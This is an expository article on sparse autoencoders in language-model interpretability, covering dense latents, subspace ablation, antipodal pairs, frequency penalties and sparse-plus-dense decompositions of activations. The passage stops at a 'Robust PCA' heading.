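# Splitting neural network activations into a sparse dictionary and a dense component

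## Sparse autoencoders and their dense latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. It reconstructs each activity vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a list of thousands or millions. Public collections of SAEs cover several model families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds one for Alibaba's Qwen3 models to earlier releases for Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Qwen. Some directions in these lists are active on a large share of all text, so they are not sparse. One response is to remove that material from the sparse list and model it separately in a dense component, a part of the activation with no sparsity constraint.

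### What an SAE decomposes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still used in research, this vector has 768 entries. In transformers such as GPT-2, every layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers affect all later ones. A small error in the residual stream can therefore spoil the model's predictions, even though quite a large error in a single sublayer's output may do little harm.

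Single neurons often respond to several unrelated contexts, so each entry of the vector can't be assumed to stand for one concept. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model represents far more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A 768-dimensional space can contain only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can contain many more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are present on any one token. A feature present on every token, however, constantly interferes with the features it overlaps.

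### Encoder, decoder and sparsity rule

An SAE takes an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and computes a much longer vector $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, then uses that vector to rebuild $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Training sets the two matrices $W$ and the two bias vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ makes most entries of $f(x)$ zero. Each entry is called a latent and has its own column of $W_{dec}$, a direction $d_i$. These columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction is the fixed vector $b_{dec}$ plus the sum of $f_i(x)\,d_i$ over the active latents. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" for the learned unit and keep "feature" for the concept the model supposedly represents, because the two may not coincide.

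The training loss has the general form

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of active latents on a token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the typical range for L0.

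The earliest SAEs for language models combined the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values. This penalty is easy to optimise, but it grows with the size of each value as well as with the number of active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that it therefore pulls every value towards zero, which makes reconstructions too weak. Halving the latents' values and doubling the decoder's columns would also halve the penalty without changing the output. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers typically hold each column at length one to prevent this.

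TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models, drops the sparsity penalty and has the encoder keep only the $k$ largest values on each token, zeroing the rest. BatchTopK keeps the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so $k$ becomes the average number of latents used per token, and a complicated token can use more than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, zeroes values below it and leaves larger values unchanged. Its penalty is L0, the number of nonzero latents. Because this count changes only in jumps, it provides no gradient for training the thresholds, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from values close to each threshold.

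To see the differences, suppose that before applying $\sigma$, the encoder of a toy SAE with four latents produces (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5) on one token and (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, −1.0) on another.

| Rule | Values kept on the first token | Values kept on the second token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.9 |
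| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.9 |

None of these rules limits how often a latent can be active across a body of text. With JumpReLU, an active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss however large its activation, so a latent can stay active on almost every token if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$ each time. With TopK, an active latent takes one of the $k$ places but adds no penalty to the loss. Only the L1 penalty heavily penalizes a latent that is always strongly active.

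### How researchers score a reconstruction

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$FVU = \frac{E\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{E\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $E$ is the average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and guessing the mean scores 1. Good SAEs can have an FVU well above 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, on its task prompts, the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents had an FVU of 0.06 at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B and 0.53 at layer 22.

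FVU counts all variance equally, including variance the model doesn't use. Splice cost avoids this problem by measuring the effect on the model's predictions. The experimenter replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and records the rise in cross-entropy, the standard loss for next-token prediction. If the loss goes from 3.0 to 3.2, the splice cost is 0.2. Some papers rescale this into "loss recovered", where 100% means no damage and 0% means the damage from replacing the activation with zeros. This scale can make serious damage look small. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

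Ablation removes a latent, usually by setting its value to zero in the reconstruction, and measures the effect. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) define a latent's importance as the resulting rise in cross-entropy. Sparse probing tests whether a known concept has a latent of its own. Karvonen and colleagues pick the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept, such as positive sentiment, and train a linear classifier on those alone. High accuracy with $k = 1$ means a single latent tracks the concept well.

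### Principal components and massive activations

Principal component analysis (PCA), which is older than sparse autoencoders, summarises a set of vectors by the directions along which they vary most. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction of greatest variance around the mean, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the earlier ones. If a two-dimensional cloud of vectors has variance 9 along its long axis and 1 across it, PC1 accounts for 90% of the variance. The first $r$ components reconstruct the data with the lowest squared error possible for any $r$ fixed directions. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions it spans, so three arrows in one plane have rank at most two. A low-rank part of a 768-dimensional activation might vary along only ten directions. PCA uses the same components for every token,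 with different coefficients, so its description is dense by design.

In language models, a few extreme values can determine the direction of PC1. Massive activations are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation vector at the first position is more than ten times as long as those at other positions. It therefore contributes more than a hundred times as much to a sum of squares. Delisle and Tan studied ten models and attribute PC1's dominance in the middle layers to massive activations. PC1 holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in those layers, so a reconstruction can have an excellent FVU even if it captures everything else poorly.

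### Latents that are active much of the time

By convention, a dense latent is one that is active on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses this threshold and notes that trained SAEs contain a substantial number of latents active on 10% to 50% of tokens. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same few dense latents across SAEs of different sizes. The densest was active on about 40% of tokens, and its activation grew stronger later in the text. The next three were active on roughly 35%, 30% and 20% of tokens and responded to early positions, the first token and repetition.

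Dense latents make up a small share of an SAE's dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues put them at under 0.06% of an SAE with 131,000 latents, which is fewer than 80. They are more common at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B than in the middle of the model. Sun and colleagues report that 21 dense latents of one type make up 20% of all dense latents at that last layer, which implies about 105 in a dictionary of 16,384, or 0.6%.

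Dense latents make up a much larger share of active latents than of the dictionary. If 105 latents are each active on at least a tenth of tokens, then more than ten of them are active on an average token. In an SAE with an L0 of 100, that would be over a tenth of all active latents. The average latent in such an SAE is active on only about one token in 160.

On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to have more dense latents than Gated SAEs, an earlier design trained with an L1 penalty. This would be expected if L1 is the only one of these sparsity rules that heavily penalizes a large, constant value, although the designs differ in other ways too.

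Dense latents can be harder to interpret than sparse ones. People and automated labelling systems both infer a latent's meaning from the passages where it is active, and passages covering 40% of all text have little in common. The measured effect varies. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the very frequent latents in their JumpReLU SAEs less interpretable than the rest. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain each latent and then use the explanation to predict which passages would activate the latent. On Gemma 3 1B, frequent latents scored only slightly worse than the others.

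A deeper problem is that the argument that sparsity picks out meaningful directions fails for the latents that are active most often. Suppose two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ are present on every token, with amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$. The directions $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 - d_2$, with amounts $(a_1 + a_2)/2$ and $(a_1 - a_2)/2$, add up to the same vector and also need two active latents. (If the second amount is sometimes negative, a further latent pointing the opposite way covers those tokens.) Counting active latents therefore gives no reason to prefer either description. If the two features rarely occurred together, the same swap would turn on two latents where one was enough, so sparsity would favour the original pair. Sun and colleagues concede that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the directions the model itself uses.

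Karvonen and colleagues warn that comparing reconstruction error at a given L0, as most work on new SAE designs does, can miss uninterpretable high-frequency latents. Developers can also suppress dense latents directly. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent latents, and an aggressive form of it eliminated every latent above the 10% threshold. But the penalty changes only the SAE, so the language model's activations still contain whatever the dense latents used to reconstruct. The SAE has to represent it with less frequent latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

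### Very large k

The pull towards dense solutions is clearest in an extreme case that Gao and colleagues studied in 2024. They reasoned that a TopK SAE can always learn the $k$ directions that explain the most variance and use them on every token. This works poorly when $k = 32$, but it may begin to compete with a truly sparse code as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activation. They looked for such solutions in GPT-2 small by taking the 768 densest latents of each SAE, one per dimension of the activation, and measuring how often these were active on average, relative to L0. Solutions with many dense latents appeared from about $k = 256$ and became pronounced at $k = 512$.

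At the same point, adding latents to the dictionary also became much less effective at reducing the error, single-latent probes for known concepts got worse, and ablating one latent no longer had a narrow effect on the model's output. The latents also looked noticeably less interpretable, though this was an informal impression. One automated score, which tests explanations built from short token patterns, moved the other way. For the smallest dictionary, with 2,048 latents, these explanations did well on average at $k = 512$ because a latent that is active nearly everywhere is trivial to predict.

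The result shows that an SAE can have low reconstruction error and a fixed number of active latents and still produce a code that is hardly sparse. It does not show that ordinary SAEs amount to principal component analysis, because a $k$ of 512 is two thirds of the model's 768 dimensions and far above what anyone uses in practice. The dense latents in a normal SAE could be a mild form of the same effect, or they could track something the model represents on most tokens. Sun and colleagues argue for the second view, but they can explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

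Every SAE of the form above already has a rudimentary dense component, the bias $b_{dec}$. It enters the reconstruction of every token, and no one counts it against sparsity or tries to interpret it. The methods that split activations extend this component from a constant vector to a principal component, a small trained subspace, a full linear map, or a prediction from earlier tokens. Each should reduce the number of dense latents almost by construction, since it takes over what they were reconstructing. A cleaner dictionary is therefore weak evidence that anyone understands the model better. It remains an open question whether structure that is always present should get its own component, and whether giving it one does anything to explain it.

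## Removing the dense directions and retraining the dictionary

In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the language model or only from SAE training. They deleted the part of each Gemma 2 2B activation that dense latents reconstruct, then trained a new SAE on what remained. Almost no dense latents formed, whereas they should form on almost any set of activations if SAE training alone produces them. Sun and colleagues conclude that dense latents reflect real structure in the model, and they present the result as a challenge to developers who try to suppress them. A few months earlier, a team at Google DeepMind had treated such latents as a flaw and changed the SAE's training penalty to remove them.

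### Deleting the dense subspace

The experiment used layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues first trained an ordinary TopK SAE on one billion tokens of web text. They then measured how often each latent was active on 100 million tokens from a second web collection and picked out the latents active on more than 10% of those tokens.

The directions of these latents span a subspace, which contains every vector that sums of their multiples can produce. Let the columns of a matrix $Q$ be perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same subspace. The part of an activation $x$ inside the subspace is $QQ^{T}x$, and subtracting it leaves

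$$x' = x - QQ^{T}x$$

Suppose an activation is (5, 2, 1) and the only dense latents point along (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). They span the first axis, so ablating that subspace leaves (0, 2, 1). Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions. Gemma Scope's SAE for this layer has about 105 dense latents, and a similar number here would span at most about 105 dimensions, under 5% of the total.

Sun and colleagues trained a new SAE on the ablated activations. As a control, they zeroed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents from the original SAE instead, and trained a third SAE. They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

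At both sizes, the SAE trained on activations without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original SAE or the control. The reduction therefore depends on which dimensions are removed, not just on removing some. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by Sun and others, reports that no new dense latents formed after the ablation.

Sun and colleagues tracked the number of dense latents during each training run and found that it levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps. This suggests that dense latents are not a temporary stage that the SAE would replace with sparser latents if it trained for longer.

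### What the result rules out

Training alone might produce dense latents. An unlucky initialisation could leave some latents active on almost every token. TopK also forces $k$ latents to be active on every token, even when a token needs fewer, and a few latents could fill the spare places. Both mechanisms would still apply to the ablated activations, so if they were the cause, new dense latents should have formed in the remaining 95% or so of the space. Few did, which is good evidence that dense latents are not purely a training artefact.

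The retraining result is much weaker evidence that each dense direction is a feature of the model. An SAE lowers its squared error most by covering the directions along which activations vary most, so it might learn dense latents for any high-variance direction, whatever that direction represents. Removing the direction would then remove the latents too. The control doesn't rule this out, because Sun and colleagues matched the number of latents but not their variance. A hundred dense latents probably account for far more variance than a hundred rare ones. A better control would remove an equal amount of variance from other directions.

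Sun and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that dense latents exist only to capture variance. If that were true, dense latents should line up with the top principal components. One pair reconstructs most of PC1, but the others lie mostly outside the top five components. The workshop paper that preceded the full study, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* by Stolfo and others, had instead reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. However, five components are few compared with roughly a hundred dense latents, and a direction can have high variance without being a principal component.

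Sun and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a dense latent could also be a blend of many sparse features. If 20 independent features are each present on 2% of tokens, at least one of them is present on about 33% of tokens, since $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$. If their directions all lean slightly the same way, a single latent pointing in the shared direction could reduce the error on all those tokens. That latent would be dense even though none of the underlying features is, and deleting the shared direction would stop it from returning when the dictionary is retrained. The same ambiguity applies to the drop in dense latents that researchers see when they add a low-rank branch beside the dictionary.

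Retraining with different random seeds gives more direct evidence about individual directions. According to the *High Frequency Latents* abstract, the subspace spanned by the dense latents is robust to the seed, but the latents themselves are not. If each dense latent were a separate feature correctly found by the SAE, the same directions should appear with every seed. This pattern fits the argument that sparsity doesn't favor either $d_1, d_2$ or $d_1 + d_2, d_1 - d_2$ when both features are always present. Latents that reconstruct PC1 are also unstable.

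Latents that aren't dense can also be unstable in this way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs across seeds, models, layers and dictionary sizes. The features that did not recur were mostly rare and responded to surface details of the text, but they too lay within lower-rank subspaces that did recur. Individually, these features had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. A reproducible subspace therefore shows that the SAE is capturing real structure in the activations, but not that this structure is important or has one natural set of axes.

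The ablation changed only the SAE's training data, so it doesn't test whether Gemma's predictions depend on the dense subspace. It also covered only one layer, and that layer is not typical. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the dense subspaces of different layers and found one shared subspace in layers 0 to 4, another in layers 10 to 22, and a marked change in the last few layers. Dense latents in the middle of the model might therefore respond differently to the same treatment.

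### Antipodal pairs

Most dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, probably because a latent's value can't be negative. If the model stores a quantity that is +2 on one token and −3 on the next, the SAE needs one latent for the positive values and another, pointing the other way, for the negative ones. The *High Frequency Latents* abstract reports that the two latents in a pair are never active together.

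To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent an antipodality score. Latent $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which it adds to the reconstruction. The score is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For an exactly opposite pair, both cosines are −1 and the score is $(-1)(-1) = 1$. For a nearly opposite pair with cosines of −0.95 and −0.96, the score is about 0.91. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found that scores close to 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1.

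The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The trend also appeared in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B and in a JumpReLU SAE for a middle layer of Gemma, so it doesn't depend on one sparsity rule or model.

An antipodal pair is in effect a one-dimensional dense component that the SAE has to build out of two latents. A single coefficient that can take either sign could replace the pair, which would free a place among the active latents. This more compact representation is a good reason to model such directions separately, but it wouldn't make them easier to interpret.

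Some dense latents also point along the SAE's bias $b_{dec}$, a constant vector that acts as a built-in dense component. These latents can strengthen or weaken the vector from token to token, so the SAE's dictionary and its dense component already overlap.

### Six classes of dense latent

The finding that the dense subspace is real does not explain what it contains. Sun and colleagues used automated tests to sort dense latents into six classes. The latents came from the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, one SAE for each layer of Gemma 2 2B.

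| Class | Test for membership | Where it mainly appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4, in either direction, with distance from the start of the text, the last newline or the last full stop | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10; position in the whole text at all depths |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way | Middle layers |
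| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in ten directions that barely affect the output scores | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first character | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Score above 0.75 when word type predicts whether the latent is active (0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
| PCA | Cosine with PC1 above 0.75 | Many layers |

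Position latents are the easiest to accept as dense features, because a model can always use information about its place in a text. One latent at layer 5 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs. Extra line breaks added for formatting did not change this pattern, which suggests that the latent tracks real paragraph breaks rather than just newline characters. But sentence and paragraph trackers are hard to tell apart, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of them are mixtures of two related features, as we would expect from the seed results.

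Meaningful-word latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the rest of the text. Whether a token belongs to this group predicts many dense latents in early layers with a score of about 0.8. At layer 2, for example, one latent is active on words that carry meaning, while its partner is active on proper nouns and on words such as "the" and "in". The researchers arrived at this category somewhat after the fact, when ordinary parts of speech predicted the latents less well.

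Alphabet latents raise or lower the chance that the next token begins with a given letter. One latent at layer 25 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most strongly begin with R. The same SAE has 114 alphabet latents, only 21 of them dense. A sparse one, for tokens beginning with "br", is active on 0.6% of tokens. Among alphabet latents, dense and sparse ones have the same kind of function, and density reflects how broad a set of tokens the latent covers.

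The nullspace class is named after the nullspace of the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every next token. Activations are large along some directions that have almost no effect on these scores. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents are strongly aligned with the ten directions that affect the scores least, but three quarters of those latents are dense. These dense latents make up 40% of all the dense latents in that SAE.

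Such a direction can still affect predictions through normalisation, which divides the activation by its length just before the unembedding. For example, suppose only the first entry of the activation (3, 4) directly affects the scores. The activation's length is 5, so normalisation turns the first entry into 0.6. If the second entry is zero, the length is 3 and the first entry becomes 1, so the scores are further apart and the model is more confident. Sun and colleagues found a pair of nullspace latents whose activity closely follows the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the pair's direction made the model more certain, and the effect shrank considerably when they held the normalisation factor fixed. This is some of the best evidence in the study because they intervened on the model and identified a mechanism. Other latents in the class had a negligible effect on uncertainty.

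Context-binding latents seem to represent different things in different texts. One latent at layer 13 is active on passages about children's mental health in one document and on restaurant promotions in another. Sun and colleagues tested pairs of these latents by giving Gemma 2 2B a passage and collecting the phrases on which each latent was active. Gemma then continued the passage, first normally and then with its activations pushed towards one latent or the other. A second language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more. For the layer 13 pair, when the push changed the verdict, the change was in the intended direction 81.5% of the time. The judge rated 2.9% of cases unclear when the phrases came from the same passage, but 70.4% when they came from other passages.

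Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers, which hold whatever the current topic is, though they can't rule out a fixed but very abstract meaning. If the register idea is right, labelling these latents by what the passages that activate them have in common across documents will fail. A low interpretability score would then be due more to the scoring method than to the latent.

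The PCA class differs from the other five. Its latents reconstruct PC1, and Sun and colleagues found no obvious meaning in them. Changing the SAE's sparsity or dictionary size neither removed these latents nor produced many more. Calling them "PCA latents" is a clear case of relabelling, because the name describes where a latent points without explaining what it does.

Even with that class included, the taxonomy covers fewer than half of the dense latents. At the last layer, the nullspace and alphabet classes together could account for up to 60%, but that figure includes nullspace latents whose function is unknown. The classification is also based on one model and one SAE per layer. The evidence suggests that some dense latents are meaningful, but the rest could still be blends, rotated mixtures of real features, or something nobody has thought to test for.

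Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a similarly mixed result for a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the outputs of a model's MLP sublayers (the parts of each layer that process every token separately) from their inputs. Brian Chen and Josh Batson looked at the transcoder's ten densest features and found plausible interpretations for six. Many of these concern tokenisation or grammar. One feature responds to commas, another to newlines, and another to words unlikely to end a sentence. Chen and Batson were surprised to find dense features in a dictionary of 30 million features, because they expected broad features to split into narrower ones at that size. They take the survival of these features as a hint that all ten have some interpretable role. Ten features interpreted by inspection are weak evidence for that, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the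 post like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

These dense features did not form antipodal pairs. The two with the most complementary meanings, one for words unlikely to end a sentence and one for words that might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson point out that there is no reason to expect such pairs, since a transcoder feature describes a step of computation and an SAE latent describes part of a stored vector. Pairing thus seems to result from how SAEs represent a line, and its absence elsewhere isn't evidence against dense features being real.

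### Penalising frequent latents

The Google DeepMind team thought that dense latents often seem uninterpretable and that SAE training does too little to prevent them. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith described a remedy in their section of a March 2025 progress update by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Let $p_i$ be the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active. The average L0 of an SAE is the sum of all the $p_i$, so a penalty on L0 depends on the average frequency and not on how unevenly it is spread across latents. One latent active on half of all tokens adds the same penalty as 50 latents active on 1% each.

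Their alternative adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Up to the choice of constants, it has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

The squared term exceeds the ordinary one when a latent's frequency is above $p_0$. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda$ omitted, the penalty for a latent active on 1% of tokens is 0.011, compared with 0.01 under the ordinary penalty. For a latent active on 50% of tokens, it is 3.0 instead of 0.5. The team kept the ordinary term because the squared term alone would penalise very rare latents too little, and training would then push all latents towards a similar frequency.

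They tested the penalty on SAEs with 131,000 latents at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It suppressed the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with an ordinary JumpReLU SAE but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

Interpretability is harder to summarise. The team scored each latent by how well a language model's explanation predicted how strongly the latent would respond to new text, but a plain average of these scores can mislead. In an extreme case, a few dense latents could do all the reconstruction while thousands of others each responded to one particular pair of words, and the average would still be very high. The team therefore weighted each latent's score by how often the latent was active, which comes closer to measuring how interpretable the active latents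 are on a typical token.

SAEs with the new penalty tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs on the weighted measure, and the team judged the overall effect neutral to positive. Gated SAEs did best at low L0. The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. SAEs with the new penalty became more interpretable as L0 rose beyond a certain point, which the team could not explain.

Smith and colleagues said they were unsure whether any of this was an improvement. They had not tried the SAEs on practical tasks such as steering, and they accepted that some dense latents might be meaningful directions that nobody had interpreted yet. They also worried that the penalty might hide the problem by splitting each dense latent into several latents that activated less often but were just as hard to interpret.

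The penalty gives some reason for this worry. Replacing a latent active on 50% of tokens with 50 latents active on 1% each cuts the penalty from 3.0 to 0.55, even if all 50 point in the same direction. The reconstruction results also give some support. The error rose only slightly, when it should have risen sharply if the dense latents carried a lot of variance and the new SAE had dropped it. Either rarer latents now reconstruct most of that variance, or the dense latents carried little to begin with. Smith and colleagues did not check which of these happened. One way to find out would be to count how many latents the new SAE uses to reconstruct the subspace of the original dense latents.

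The harm from splitting a dense latent depends on what it represented. Splitting an alphabet latent for R into latents for "ra", "re" and so on might produce narrower latents that are just as clear. But splitting the pair that tracks the model's uncertainty into one latent for legal text, another for recipes and so on would make a single mechanism look like many, each with its own label that might score well on interpretability.

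A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that presents the penalty, made a similar objection. Dense latents might be axes of a dense subspace or of a common multidimensional feature. If so, splitting them would take the SAE further from the model's own features even as its scores improved. The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc, because the ordinary sparsity penalty at least relates to a well-defined goal, describing the activations as briefly as possible, while no comparable goal explains why the spread of frequencies should matter.

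The team conceded that a pathology of this kind was plausible and described the penalty as a proof of concept. On the second point, they answered that machine learning has often succeeded with ad hoc training methods, which are fine as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter agreed with the principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores do this. Context-binding latents give some support to that doubt, since an SAE could improve its scores by splitting these latents into topic-specific pieces.

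Despite these reservations, McDougall and colleagues used a version of this frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2, combined with a main penalty that holds L0 near a target. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the SAEs in the release were trained with the frequency penalty, so they contain few dense latents. Sun and colleagues would prefer SAEs that reserve part of their capacity for dense subspaces, so that this structure can be represented outside the sparse dictionary.

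## Modelling an activation as a sparse part plus a dense part

To reserve part of an SAE for dense subspaces, as Sun and colleagues propose, a developer has to add a term to its reconstruction. The full description of an activation then becomes

$$x = \bar{x} + Uc + Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a constant vector, usually the mean activation. The $r$ columns of $U$ are the dense directions, and $r$ is much smaller than the activation's dimension. The vector $c$ holds one coefficient for each dense direction. These coefficients can be positive or negative, and they can be nonzero on every token. The dictionary is $D$, the vector $z$ holds the sparse latent values, and $\varepsilon$ is the error.

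L0 doesn't count the entries of $c$, so an SAE with 60 active latents and 24 dense directions has an L0 of 60 even though it uses 84 coefficients per token. Some of its advantage over an ordinary SAE with the same L0 could come from the extra coefficients.

### Where the dense directions come from

All the methods learn $D$ and $z$, but they obtain the dense component in different ways. The PC1 bypass of Delisle and Tan computes one direction from the data in advance, and $c$ is the activation's projection onto it. Sun and colleagues take their subspace from the dense latents of a first SAE and discard $Uc$. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues train a narrow linear branch beside the dictionary, so $U$ and $D$ adjust to each other.

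*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fits a linear map from the activation to an already trained SAE's error. *Priors in Time* (2025) uses learned attention to predict part of each activation from earlier tokens, and requires the remainder to be perpendicular to the prediction. The method's dense directions can therefore change from token to token, so no single $U$ describes them.

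| Method | Dense component | When the method sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | A constant vector | During dictionary training |
| Centring | The mean activation | Before training |
| PC1 bypass | One principal component | Before training |
| Ablation by Sun and colleagues | The span of an earlier SAE's dense latents, later discarded | Before training the second SAE |
| Low-rank branch of Deng, Jin and colleagues | A few trained directions | During dictionary training |
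| Linear map of Engels and colleagues | A linear function of the whole activation | After dictionary training |
| *Priors in Time* | A prediction from earlier tokens | Learned, and different for each token |

### Two meanings of "dense"

"Dense" can describe a signal that is always active but needs only a few dimensions, such as a token's position in the text, or a signal spread thinly over hundreds of dimensions. A low-rank term can represent only the first kind.

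A stylised model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) contains both:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ and the amounts $a$ and $b$ are fixed. The random vector $g$ is Gaussian, with equal variance in each of $k-1$ other directions, scaled so that its expected squared length is one. One dense direction can represent $a\,v_1$ completely. Since $a$ doesn't vary, the constant $\bar{x}$ could also represent it without any dense direction.

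The Gaussian part is much harder to capture. Any $r$ of its directions account for a fraction $r/(k-1)$ of its expected squared length, so a branch with 24 directions captures 2.4% when $k$ is 1,001. A sparse code can pick the largest coordinates on each token, but even the largest 64 out of 1,000 would capture only about a third of the squared length.

Engels and colleagues assume this diffuse kind. They start from a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which only some of a model's features correspond to directions, and write

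$$x = \sum_i w_i\,y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x)$$

Engels and colleagues model an activation $x$ as $\sum_i w_i y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x)$, where the $y_i$ are feature directions and the $w_i$ are sparse amounts. $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ might be Gaussian noise, nonlinear features, or anything else that doesn't fit into a low-dimensional linear subspace. They infer that a sparse dictionary can't learn it. The error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) then has three sources: $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$, features too rare for the SAE to have learned, and mistakes in the directions and amounts of the features it did learn. They use this model to explain why a linear function of the activation can predict much of an SAE's error.

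They call for applying combined sparse-dense autoencoders to language models. In their conclusion, they also suggest adding "low-rank dense side channels" to SAEs, because some subspaces seem hard for SAEs to learn. Such a channel could capture a subspace of a few dimensions, but it couldn't represent $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ as they define it. A low-rank branch that works well is therefore evidence for the few-dimensional kind of density, but not for or against their diffuse term.

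A diffuse signal is also hard to distinguish from many sparse features that the dictionary has missed. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) developed measures of how sparse a set of activations is and tested them on synthetic data. They warn that the measures may get worse when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sums of features start to look approximately Gaussian. Part of $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ could therefore be ordinary features that a larger dictionary would find. They also found that token embeddings from the BERT, TinyStories and GPT families were much sparser than Gaussian data, as were activations at all layers of four BERT models. Activations are therefore not entirely diffuse, although this doesn't show how large a diffuse remainder might be.

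Engels and colleagues tested whether they could at least measure such a remainder. They used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations with known sparse features, hid some of the latents, and added Gaussian noise to represent $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the amount of noise they had added. But the method did not work as expected on sparse sums of random directions, even without noise. Its accuracy therefore depends on real features being arranged like SAE latents, which is hard to check independently.

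### Robust PCA

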